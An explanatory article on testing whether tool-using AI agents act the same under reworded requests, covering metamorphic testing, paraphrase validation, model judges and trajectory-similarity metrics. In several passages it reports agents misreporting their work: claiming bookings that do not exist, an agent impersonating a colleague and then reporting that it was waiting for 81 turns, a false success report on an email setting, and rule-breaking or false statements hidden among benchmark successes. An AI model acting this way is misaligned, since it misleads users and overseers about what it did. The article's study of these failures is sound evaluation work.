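# Paraphrase Invariance in Tool-Using AI Agents as a Test of Reliability

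## What it means for an agent to treat two wordings alike

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling software tools, reading what they return and deciding what to do next. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, and they can ask for the same thing in many ways. An agent is paraphrase invariant if it acts equivalently on all of them. This matters to users, who do not choose their words with the software in mind. It may also matter to testers, because a plan that changes when only the wording does could be a sign that the agent is about to fail or has misread the request. Whether it is a good sign depends first on what "acting equivalently" means.

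Agents of this kind already handle purchases. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes personal agents that can start a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) reports that US subscribers can approve an agent's purchases through a wallet in ChatGPT. But United Airlines considers bookings by AI agents a security risk and a possible breach of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

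### A booking, step by step

Suppose a user writes, "Book me a flight to New York that leaves on Friday morning." The agent has the travel tools that Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, a test suite for agents, supplies for tasks like this one. They search for flights, hold a seat, confirm a booking and fetch an itinerary. A good run might look like this (the arguments and flight numbers are invented):

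```
search_flights(destination="New York", date="2026-12-11", departs="morning")
    -> NY204 at 08:00, NY310 at 09:30
hold_flight(flight="NY204")
    -> held
confirm_booking(flight="NY204", passenger="R. Osei")
    -> confirmed
```

The run contains three tool calls. Each consists of a tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the agent fills in, such as the date or the flight number. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, writes a call as a pair $c_i = (\mathrm{name}_i, \mathbf{a}_i)$, where $\mathbf{a}_i$ maps each parameter to its value, and a run as a sequence of such pairs followed by a final reply. The calls and their results make up the trajectory. The plan is the sequence of steps the agent intends to take, which here is search, hold, confirm. Some agents write out their plan before they start, but with others an observer can only infer it from the trajectory.

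The end state is the condition of the environment afterwards, here one confirmed reservation on NY204 in the passenger's name. What the agent tells the user is a separate matter. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* draws the line with this very example: an agent may announce that it has booked the flight when the database holds no reservation. Gupta's travel tasks therefore ignore the announcement and inspect the database, where the reservation must have the status "confirmed" and the expected passenger. (A check of those two fields alone would miss a second, unwanted ticket. An end state is only as complete as the list of things somebody thought to look at.)

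### Three things that could stay the same

Now the user words the request differently: "Get me on a plane to New York this Friday, leaving in the morning." Gupta describes a task as four things: a description in words, a starting state, a set of tools and a verifier, a function that inspects the final state and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. A paraphrase replaces only the description. If NY204 sells out between the two runs, the starting state has changed too, so a difference in behaviour is only weak evidence about the effect of the wording.

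The strictest requirement is that the tool calls match. Under the "Get me on a plane" wording, the agent might search Kennedy and LaGuardia airports separately and fetch the user's itinerary to look for a clash before holding and confirming NY204. It would make the same reservation with five calls instead of three. The traveller has no reason to care about the difference, but a company that has to audit how its agents work might. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that varying sequences of actions make compliance harder to check.

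A looser standard requires the end states to match but allows the calls to differ. Gupta judges rewordings this way. This standard still requires a definition of a match. NY310 at 09:30 also leaves on Friday morning. If the agent books NY204 under one wording and NY310 under the other, the two databases differ, yet each contains what the user asked for. A field-by-field comparison would count this as a discrepancy, even though the user left the choice open.

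In the loosest sense, an agent treats two wordings alike if it is equally likely to succeed with either, so that the user has the same chance of getting a suitable booking. This is a matter of probability because agents do not behave identically from run to run. Anthropic notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another. Rabanser and colleagues measure something close to this kind of invariance by dividing an agent's accuracy on paraphrased tasks by its accuracy on the originals and capping the result at 1. Their ratio covers a whole set of tasks, so it can stay at 1 even when rewording changes the results on individual tasks. If rewording makes the agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, its overall accuracy does not change.

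Checking only whether the agent succeeded also hides differences between failures. For example, "Book me a flight" might lead the agent to confirm a seat for 18 December, a week late, while "Get me on a plane" might lead it to hold NY204 and never confirm. Both runs fail, so this check treats them as alike, even though the first traveller has paid for a useless ticket and the second has no ticket and has paid nothing. Gupta's formula has the same problem. It requires the verifier to return the same value for both final states, $v(S_f, S_0) = v(S'_f, S_0)$, and two unrelated failures satisfy that equation as well as two good bookings do. Gupta's accompanying text is stricter than the formula because it requires equivalent end states.

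### A test that needs no answer key

Checking a booking is easy when someone has written down the right one, but often nobody has. Software testers call a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones an oracle. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to find faults without one.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route from x to y in a network whose links run both ways. If the network is large, nobody can tell by inspection whether the reported distance is the shortest. But the shortest distance from y to x must be the same, so the tester swaps the endpoints and runs the program again. If the two distances differ, the tester knows the program has a fault, even without knowing the true distance. Chen and colleagues add that the path may differ, since two routes can be equally short. Gupta makes much the same allowance for agents, where the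 end state corresponds to the distance and the calls correspond to the route.

Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. For paraphrases it has the form

$$x \sim x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \equiv f(x'),$$

where $x \sim x'$ means that the two requests are paraphrases, $f$ is the agent, and $\equiv$ stands for whichever kind of sameness the tester has chosen. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey that Chen co-wrote, stress that the relation is a necessary condition of correctness. Any correct system satisfies it, so a system that violates it has gone wrong on at least one of the inputs. The test does not reveal which one. Nor does the inference run backwards: a system can satisfy the relation and be wrong on both.

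Language researchers took up the idea well before tool-using agents were common. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems, and modelled two of its three types of test on metamorphic tests. In an invariance test, the tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the system's prediction. For instance, replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of these location-switching tests, which required no human labels for the tweets.

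CheckList's notion of invariance is broader than the one at issue here, because it covers inputs that have the same sentiment but different meanings, such as a tweet about Canada and a tweet about Cuba. The outputs it compares are also much simpler. Two sentiment labels are either the same or different, whereas an agent produces a trajectory and a changed database, so $\equiv$ is much harder to define for agents.

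de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, give a usable criterion for the other symbol. They count a transformation as preserving meaning if any correct solution to the original problem is also correct for the transformed one, and vice versa. They had science and mathematics problems in mind and tested no tool use, but the criterion carries over: two requests are paraphrases if every booking that would satisfy one would satisfy the other.

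In practice, these tests tend to go wrong in the rewording. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, describes a large set of metamorphic tests on language models. The research group examined 937 violations by hand and found that about 62% were true positives. Terragni attributes false alarms to rewordings that accidentally changed the meaning, to differing outputs that were both acceptable, and to the difficulty of deciding automatically whether two texts agree. These were text tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering. Inspecting a database instead of a sentence should make outputs easier to compare, but it doesn't prevent a paraphrase from changing the request.

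### Rewording, rerunning and being right

The shortest-path argument assumes that a program always returns the same output for the same input, but agents often do not. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero wherever the models allowed it. They still expected runs to vary because of arithmetic rounding and changes in server load. They treat repeatability under one wording and robustness to paraphrase (for example, "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription") as separate properties, each with its own measurements.

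Random variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of wording. Suppose the agent books NY204 in 70% of runs and NY310 in the other 30%, under both wordings. A tester who runs each wording once will see different bookings with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. But two runs of the *same* wording also disagree 42% of the time. This second figure is the rerun baseline. The excess disagreement, which is the disagreement between wordings minus the baseline, is therefore zero. De Zarzà and colleagues build such a baseline into their tests by including an "identity" version, which is the original problem left unchanged.

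An agent can also be perfectly repeatable and still be sensitive to wording. Suppose it always books NY204 when the user says "Book me a flight" and always books NY310 when the user says "Get me on a plane". Rerunning either request on its own would never reveal that the wording decides the flight. For an agent with some randomness, it is therefore sensible to require that the whole distribution of behaviour be the same under each wording, which a single pair of runs can't establish.

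Correctness is also separate from paraphrase invariance. An agent that always takes "Friday" to mean the Friday of the following week books the wrong day under every wording, yet it passes every paraphrase test. An agent that does nothing is also consistently wrong in most cases. Agents that are always wrong can score well on repeatability too. The outcome-consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use gives full marks when an agent fails a task on all five attempts, because they wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy.

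Reliability and invariance have one logical connection. An agent that succeeds in every run under every wording has the same chance of success under every wording. Its tool calls may still vary, so it can fail an invariance test that compares calls. An agent that never succeeds can also pass every invariance test.

### Early steps and irreversible ones

When a chatbot answers two wordings of a request differently, the user can discard one of the answers. An agent uses the result of each step in the next, so an early difference affects later steps. If it searches for the wrong date, the hold and confirmation calls will use the same wrong date, and neither will look odd by itself.

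Differences between reruns tend to start early. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, with the wording fixed, and found that 60% of first differences between runs fell within the first two steps. Some of these tasks needed only one or two calls, so part of that figure reflects short runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that a Llama model's agreement with itself across reruns fell from 0.38 at the first step to 0.27 at the second and 0.13 at the third. Neither study tested reworded requests, but they show that runs can diverge within a step or two even when the request stays the same. Rewording a request could also change what an agent does at those early steps.

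Early errors can also take a long time to show. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and a visible symptom was another 67% of the run. In 72% of the failures, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run ended. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. To check its results, Wang and colleagues compared them with human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. In 37 of those, the model placed the origin earlier than the humans did.

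They also describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a repository's location over the office chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, and nobody restored the account's name.

That leftover account shows one reason an agent's work is hard to undo. An operator can return the agent to an earlier point in its run, but changes to outside systems remain. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

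Payments are a difficult case because ordinary payment software can recognise an accidental repeat by matching the retry to the original request. Wang and colleagues note that an agent writes a new request each time, so the retry may differ in form or content and get past the check. If `confirm_booking` times out after the airline has taken the money, and the agent tries again with the passenger's name spelled out in full, the traveller may end up buying two tickets.

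## Which rewordings should leave the action unchanged

Whether the same results would satisfy two requests, and so whether they are paraphrases, can depend on the situation. Let $A(x, s)$ be the set of acceptable end states for request $x$ when the agent starts in situation $s$. The requests $x$ and $x'$ are interchangeable in that situation if

$$A(x, s) = A(x', s).$$

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, a study of simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. They wanted only rewordings that would require a competent robot to do exactly the same thing "in every situation", so the two sets must be equal for every $s$.

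### Five hard cases

"Miami, Florida" and "Miami, FL" name the same city, so an agent has no reason to book different flights. It might still copy the user's spelling into the search call, which is harmless if the search tool accepts both forms. If the tool accepts only one, the agent should convert the other. A scoring program that compares the argument with a single stored answer will mark the harmless variant as an error. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, a benchmark for tool-using models, note that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reworded requests and altered toolkits, and traced many errors to mismatched argument values. If the original request says only "Miami", adding "Florida" resolves an ambiguity, because Oklahoma has a Miami too. Li and colleagues told the model that wrote their rewordings not to resolve ambiguities.

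"Put a book on the side table" and "Put a novel on the side table" call for the same action if the only book in the room is a novel. If there is also a cookbook, a robot could reasonably choose it for the first request but not the second. The training set in *CoTinyVLA* (2026), a paper on a small robot model, substitutes "dark bowl" for "black bowl", which is safe only if there is no navy bowl on the table. Whether a rewording should change the result also depends on the purpose of the task. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, point out that "tallest building" and "highest building" should get the same answer, but changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may rightly raise its sentiment score.

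A polite question is usually meant as a command. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), which uses a text-based simulation of household chores, human checkers had to accept a rewording if it kept the same object, destination, handling (such as cleaning or heating) and number of items, whatever its tone or sentence form. "Could you put a book on the side table?" passes. "The side table is missing a book" is harder to judge because it could be a request or just a remark, and the checkers had to reject anything too vague to tell. A household robot that people address only to assign chores might sensibly fetch a book anyway, but a travel-booking agent told "I still don't have a flight to New York" should probably ask before it spends any money.

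If "urgently" is added to the New York request, every Friday-morning flight still meets the stated conditions, but the user may now prefer NY204 at 08:00 to NY310 at 09:30. It would be sensible for an agent to pick the earlier flight or skip a question about seats, but not to pay without the usual approval. Li and colleagues told their judge to reject any rewording that adds an instruction about how fast the robot should work. Zhou and colleagues deliberately add "Please use the quickest method" to some requests as a new requirement that affects which tool the model should choose.

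Finally, the user might write in Spanish. The booking should be the same, though the reply should be in Spanish and the agent may have to turn "Nueva York" into a name the search tool accepts. Numeric dates cause more trouble, because an American who types 11/12 usually means 12 November and a Spaniard usually means 11 December. The language of the request is therefore reasonable evidence of which day the user means. A tester who wants a true paraphrase should spell out the month.

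### Changes that test something else

Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers. Only some involve paraphrasing; others involve typing errors, shuffled sentences, irrelevant additions or translation. A robustness score that averages over several of these relations is hard to interpret, because they test different abilities and some alter the request.

Formatting changes are the cleanest test because they keep every word, so a different answer can't be blamed on a shift in meaning. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which presents the authors' testing tool, gives an example in which GPT-4o was asked a question about what glaciers form. The model answered "unknown", which was correct given the text it had to rely on. After the tool inserted extra spaces, the model answered "cirque", the name for the place where a glacier forms.

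Typos are harmless when the reader can recover the intended word, but much less so when they appear in a tool argument. Zhou and colleagues told the model that generated their typos to leave proper nouns alone, yet one hospital booking still contained a patient called "Jonh" and a "Dr. Smmith". An agent that stops to check the spelling has good reason to behave differently from one that received the clean version.

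The relations that Cho and colleagues collected include two kinds of reordering. Shuffling sentences should leave the output unchanged, but changing the order of actions should alter it. "Cancel my old ticket and then book the new one" leaves the traveller without a seat if the booking fails, whereas booking first keeps the old one. Adding irrelevant sentences tests whether the agent can tell that they don't affect the request. "I love New York in December" should have no effect, but "my daughter is coming too" may call for a second ticket.

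A correction in the middle of a task is not a paraphrase. If the user says "Actually, make it Saturday" after the agent has put a Friday seat on NY204 on hold, both the request and the situation have changed, so the agent should release the seat and search again.

Even careful studies mix some of these together. AgentRobustBench groups all changes to what the agent reads, so it combines typos and rewordings in the user's request with rewordings of the tools' documentation, which leave the request unchanged. The typo set that Li and colleagues used includes some sentences that the generating model also rephrased, so failures on that set can't be attributed to typos alone.

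### From generated rewordings to a test set

Large benchmarks contain too many questions for people to reword by hand, as *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) notes. The usual solution is to have a language model do it. The prompt in that study asks for five versions of each question that keep the meaning and avoid negations. Li and colleagues added more checks for their 40 robot tasks:

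1. Claude Opus 5 wrote ten candidates for each task in each of five styles, such as synonym swaps and structural rewrites. That makes 2,000 candidates. The model had instructions to keep every object, colour, spatial relation and goal, and to add nothing.
2. A different model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each candidate with the original instruction and judged whether the two were equivalent.
3. A program turned both sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. It then computed their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and discarded any candidate below 0.55.
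4. From the survivors, the program picked seven phrasings per task and style that were as far apart as possible, so that the set would be varied.

The whole process cost $7.25. It rejected 118 candidates, 115 of them because of the judge and only 3 because of the embedding threshold.

One rejected candidate shows why the threshold did so little. It replaced "place" in the original instruction with "drop". The judge objected that this changed careful placement into dropping, which matters if the object is a bowl. The candidate's cosine similarity was 0.93, while the structural rewrites that passed both filters averaged only 0.86 and a more conversational set averaged 0.81. A threshold strict enough to exclude "drop" would therefore have excluded most of the good rewordings too. Embeddings are useful for catching off-topic candidates, but they barely change when a single word changes the action.

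### How well the rewordings hold up

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write most of their rewordings, with instructions to leave names, places, numbers and dates unchanged. They checked a sample of the finished rewordings by having a second model, GPT-5.4, score pairs of texts from 1 to 5. A 5 meant identical intent and information, a 3 meant that some parameter or constraint had become ambiguous, and a 1 or 2 meant that the intent had shifted or broken.

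| What changed | Pairs checked | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| User's request, reworded | 50 | 5.00 |
| Tool description, reworded | 50 | 4.98 |
| User's request, with typos | 50 | 4.94 |
| Parameter description, reworded | 46 | 4.72 |

No pair scored below 3. The parameter descriptions scored lowest because they are so short that changing one word can change the meaning. In one, "standard deviation" became "variance measure". A variance is the square of a standard deviation, so an agent asked for numbers with a standard deviation of 2 might pass 4 to the tool.

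Even if the judge never erred, a perfect average across 50 pairs of reworded requests would be compatible with a fault rate of up to about 6% in the full set. The judge also assessed tool calls, not replies. It gave a 5 to "What day is it today?" and "What is the date today?" because both need the same lookup, although someone who asks the first may just want to hear "Friday".

A human check of the robot instructions gave a much worse result. One author reviewed 240 paraphrases that the judge had approved and the experiments had used, and decided that 78 (32%) changed the task. One published example describes the bowl as "wedged" between a plate and a ramekin, where the original has it only between them. The author did not record reasons and knew the study's hypotheses, so another reader might have rejected fewer. When Li and colleagues recalculated the effects of rewording using only the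 pairs this author accepted, every estimate stayed inside its original 95% interval. The faulty paraphrases therefore don't seem to explain the main findings, but the check shows that a model judge with strict written rules can pass many rewordings that a person would reject.

### Judges are sensitive to wording too

A model that judges paraphrases is also following an instruction, and its verdicts may depend on how that instruction is worded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), using five models on tasks such as rating answers and summaries. For each type of judge, they compared the scores produced by the original prompt and four rewordings that human reviewers had checked. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

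When the researchers ran an unchanged prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. Across the rewordings, it averaged 0.40 in their results table but 0.24 in their text. Either figure is a large drop, and the repeated runs rule out ordinary randomness as the main cause. Human annotators working from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, but the researchers had rescaled that figure, so the comparison is rough. The task closest to judging paraphrases asked how far two texts contain the same information. Kappa on that task averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-VL to 0.54 for GPT-4o.

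Some of this disagreement may be legitimate. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and its rewording asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal paragraph could be understandable without being clear and easy to comprehend. People who compared the prompts rated them, on average, 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task, which is high but leaves room for some difference in meaning. Embeddings were again little help in deciding whether the prompts were equivalent. Similarity between prompts ranged from 0.92 to 0.95, while agreement between the resulting scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.7.

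Zhou and colleagues and Li and colleagues each report results from one judge with one set of instructions, so rewording the judge's prompt might have changed the scores or rejections. One precaution is to judge each paraphrase with several prompts and keep only those that pass under all of them. Subasic and colleagues found that combining prompts selectively gave 86% of the robustness of using all five, at about twice the cost of a single prompt instead of five times.

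### How many alarms are false

A bad paraphrase in a test set can make a sound system look faulty. The study by Cho and colleagues, on which Terragni's article drew, gives the best measure of how often this happens in text tasks. They ran 561,267 tests, using 36 of their 191 relations on three models, and recorded violations in 18% of them. They inspected a sample of the violations by hand.

Their introduction reports a "true positive (FP) rate" of around 60%, so it is unclear whether 60% of the alarms were real or false. The results section supports Terragni's figure of 62% for real faults, which means about 38% were false alarms. The number of violations inspected is also inconsistent, given as 937 in the introduction and 967 in the results. The larger number fits the design better, because the researchers drew three violations for each of three models on each of 108 task-relation pairs,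 which would give at most 972.

The 62% is an average over kinds of test, not the share of real faults among all the violations, because every combination was sampled equally. *LLMORPH* reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. One test misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile but still required the same answer. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. Asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model might answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, and both are true. The program that compared answers also sometimes failed to recognise that two differently worded answers both meant "unknown".

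Only checking the paraphrases themselves can catch the bad ones, because rerunning the tests does not expose them. Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 failing tests until each had run ten times. Of the false alarms caused by faulty input changes, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. For example, if a supposed paraphrase turns "leaves on Friday morning" into "arrives on Friday morning", a good agent will consistently book a different flight from the one it books for the original request. Subtracting the rerun baseline removes disagreement due to chance but not this kind, which then looks like a stable effect of wording.

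### Requests that should change the action

Even if every paraphrase in a test set is good, an agent that ignores its instruction and always books NY204 will pass every invariance test, so a tester also needs requests that should produce different behaviour. Terragni describes relations of this kind for text. If two people in a sentence swap places and their relationship is not symmetrical, the model's answer should flip. For a travel agent, the equivalent would be swapping the origin and the destination.

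A small change in meaning is not always enough. An agent may fetch the same novel when asked for "a book" and when asked for "a novel", and be right both times. A proper control needs two requests that no single result could satisfy:

$$A(x, s) \cap A(x', s) = \varnothing.$$

Li and colleagues built such a control for robots. They left the scene and the test for success as they were, but gave the robot the instruction for another task. If it still completed the original task, it had not needed the instruction. They preferred this to leaving the instruction blank, because a robot that fails with a blank might simply be reacting badly to strange input. From the two success rates they calculated the share of success that depends on language:

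$$\text{language share} = \frac{\text{success with the right instruction} - \text{success with the wrong one}}{\text{success with the right instruction}}.$$

When the robot model OpenVLA-OFT had to put a named grocery item in a basket, it succeeded in 98.0% of attempts with the right instruction and 96.4% with the wrong one, a language share of only 2%. The scene alone was enough to determine which item to pick up. Rewording the instruction changed the success rate by 1.6 points, which is within the noise, and a tester who looked only at that number would have concluded that the model understood paraphrases. In another group of tasks, which had different goals but shared one scene, the wrong instruction reduced the same model's success rate from 100% to zero. The language share is an upper limit on how much success depends on the instruction, since a wrong instruction can itself cause failures.

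Swapping whole tasks is a coarse control, because a system could pass it and still miss the difference between "place" and "drop". Li and colleagues found a possible example. After they trained a model on paraphrases, it completed the original task almost as often when given rewordings that one author had labeled as changing the task as when given the original instruction. Either the training had taught the model to overlook real differences, or the labels were too strict about how an instruction picked out the right bowl. Because only one person had labeled the rewordings, the results could not show which explanation was right.

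These controls detect an agent that isn't reading the request, but they miss one that always misreads it in the same way, because finding that error requires someone who knows the right answer. If an agent always books a week late, changing "Friday" to "Saturday" will move the booking by a day, as it should, but the date will still be wrong. In about 27% of Cho and colleagues' tests, the metamorphic relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong.

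## How to measure the difference between two plans

Suppose a tester runs the agent on two good paraphrases of the flight request. Given "Book me a flight", the agent searches, holds a seat and confirms it. Given "Get me on a plane", it does the same but views the traveller's itinerary before holding the seat. Both runs end with one ticket on NY204. The size of the difference between the plans depends on what the tester compares. To judge how much of it comes from the wording, the tester also needs to know what the agent does when it gets the same request again.

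### Tool names

The usual starting point is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. Here a single insertion is enough, so the distance is 1. Dividing by the length of the longer list, 4, and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity of 0.75. Yagubyan averages this figure over all pairs of $N$ runs and calls the result tool-sequence similarity:

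$$\mathrm{TSS} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{j<j'} \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{EditDist}(s_j, s_{j'})}{\max(|s_j|, |s_{j'}|)}\right),$$

where $s_j$ is the list of tool names in run $j$. To compare two wordings, a tester would use pairs that take one run from each.

Rabanser and colleagues use the same edit distance alongside a measure that looks only at how often each tool appears. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of calls that go to each tool in the two runs, and let $m$ be the average of $p$ and $q$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

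$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{m_k}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the two runs have identical shares of calls to each tool and 1 when they have no tool in common. In the example, one run gives a third of its calls to each of three tools and the other gives a quarter to each of four. Their divergence is 0.14, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.86.

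The table compares five other runs with "search, hold, confirm".

| Other run | Edit similarity | 1 − JSD | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| search, view itinerary, hold, confirm | 0.75 | 0.86 | one ticket |
| search, hold, confirm, confirm | 0.75 | 0.98 | one ticket, or two |
| search, hold | 0.67 | 0.81 | no ticket |
| search, hold, confirm, search, hold, confirm | 0.50 | 1.00 | two tickets |
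| confirm, hold, search | 0.33 | 1.00 | no ticket |

Edit similarity gives a harmless extra look at the itinerary the same score as a second attempt to pay, because each adds one call. In a run of 40 calls, either would leave the similarity at 0.975. The divergence ignores the order of calls and how many times the agent repeats the whole job, so an agent that does the whole job twice, and buys two tickets, gets a perfect score. Exact match, the strictest measure in *GRAFT* (2026), a paper on planning with tools, would give all five runs zero.

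The two similarities are more useful together. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, moved the descriptions of programming tasks into an issue tracker, so that the agent had to fetch them. For an agent built on the model Kimi-K2, similarity in the mix of actions was 0.931 but similarity in their order was only 0.549. The agent was using much the same tools in a different sequence. (This was a change to the environment, not a paraphrase.)

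Raj and colleagues also suggest giving late edits more weight, because early differences may be harmless exploration. For a booking, weighting each call by its effect would be more direct. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating. Viewing an itinerary is a read and confirming a seat is a write, so an extra confirmation should add far more to the measured difference than an extra look-up.

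### Arguments

None of these measures would register a booking for the wrong week, because the tool names would be the same. Yagubyan therefore also compares arguments. If $f(c)$ is the set of name–value pairs in call $c$, the overlap between two calls is

$$J(c, c') = \frac{|f(c) \cap f(c')|}{|f(c) \cup f(c')|},$$

and argument consistency is the average of $J$ over all pairs of runs and all steps that both runs reach.

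Suppose two searches have the same destination and time of day but dates a week apart. They share two of four distinct pairs, so the overlap is 0.5. The overlap would also be 0.5 if the dates were the same but one was written "2026-12-11" and the other "11 December 2026". The tester therefore has to convert values to a common format first, as with "Miami, Florida" and "Miami, FL".

Yagubyan matches calls by position, which causes trouble when one run has an extra step. In the booking example, the two searches line up, but then "hold" meets "view itinerary" and "confirm" meets "hold". Yagubyan treats calls to different tools as having nothing in common, so the average over the three shared positions is 0.33, even though every call that appears in both runs has identical arguments. (Taken literally, the formula gives 0.5, because the hold and the confirmation both contain the flight number.)

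*M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that handle images as well as text, avoids this by matching calls to the same tool wherever they occur. The search, hold and confirmation would then match perfectly, leaving the itinerary call unmatched. The benchmark also accepts arguments that are similar but not identical. That helps with free text such as a search query but is risky for dates, since two dates a week apart can differ by a single character.

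### Reordering that makes no difference

Suppose a third wording leads the agent to view the itinerary before it searches. The edit distance from "search, view itinerary, hold, confirm" is 2, and the similarity is 0.5. This reordering scores lower than the extra call did, even though the order doesn't matter because neither look-up depends on the other's result.

To treat the two runs as the same, a tester has to specify which calls must come before which others. This specification is a partial order, which fixes the order of some pairs of steps and leaves the rest open. For the basic booking, the search must come before the hold, and the hold must come before the confirmation.

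The theory comes from the study of programs that do several things at once. *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages* (2025) gives the standard definition, under which two sequences are equivalent if repeated swaps of neighbouring, independent actions turn one into the other. Each class of equivalent sequences corresponds to one partial order of labelled steps, as *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) explains. One natural repair to edit distance is therefore to take the smallest distance between any equivalents of the two runs:

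$$d_{\sim}(s, t) = \min_{s' \sim s,\; t' \sim t} \mathrm{EditDist}(s', t').$$

This is 0 for the reordered look-ups and still 1 for the added one.

The hard part is deciding which calls are independent. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) links two calls when an argument of the later one comes from the result of the earlier one. This rule would correctly link the hold to the search that supplied the flight number, but it can miss the link between viewing the itinerary and confirming the booking. An agent that views the itinerary to check for a clash must do so before it confirms, even if the confirmation call uses no value from the itinerary. The itinerary also changes once the booking exists. The look-up can therefore go in any of the three places before the confirmation, but not after it.

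*ParaAgent* (2026) allows for a tool to depend on a state as well as on a value. It used votes from language models to identify dependencies among 50,011 tools, and separated hard dependencies from soft orderings that may vary with the task. About 71% of the 147,503 accepted links were soft. A tester therefore often needs to look at the particular request, as well as the tools, to determine the order.

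Benchmarks use such graphs in different ways. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) lists every valid order of the calls, including orders with parallel calls. *ToolSandbox* (2024) looks for the best match between a run and a graph of milestones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) checks only whether the consequential calls occurred, which allows any route to them. It does not penalize repeated calls, so a run that confirms the booking twice would pass. A tester who uses this check for purchases should also compare how many times each consequential call occurred.

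### End states

Comparing end states avoids the need to compare routes. The score is 1 if the two final databases match and 0 if they don't, so the two booking runs score 1. The result depends on how carefully the tester compares the fields. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes an agent that had to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent stored text in a field that needed a true-or-false value. The software treated any non-empty text as true, so the reply stayed on, but the agent reported success and quoted the stored value as evidence. A comparison that ignored the field's type could have accepted that value as correct.

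Some failures do not show up in the database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, adds checks for requirements that cannot be verified from the database. One of its examples of failure in booking tasks is disclosing a partner's confidential information.

Such failures may be common among apparent successes. Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as breaking a company rule or telling the customer something false. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that on a related benchmark, 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score skipped or broke at least one required procedure. Cao and colleagues relied on GPT-5 to find most violations, and their manual review found faults in the benchmark,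 so their exact shares are uncertain. Even so, an agent can leave the database in the same state under two wordings of a request but get the customer's consent first under only one of them.

### Success rates

The coarsest comparison is the capped accuracy ratio that Rabanser and colleagues call prompt robustness:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},\, 1\right),$$

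where $\mathrm{Acc}_0$ is accuracy on the original requests and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{para}}$ is accuracy on the paraphrases. It is cheap to compute and easy to read, and in their tests it varied substantially between models.

This ratio can stay at 1 even when many tasks change outcome. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks under each wording but fails a different 20 each time, 40 tasks have changed outcome. With $N$ tasks and the same accuracy $a$ under both wordings, up to $2N\min(a, 1-a)$ tasks can change, so at 50% accuracy every task could change. Because the ratio is capped at 1, it would also be 1 if rewording the requests raised an agent's accuracy from 60% to 80%.

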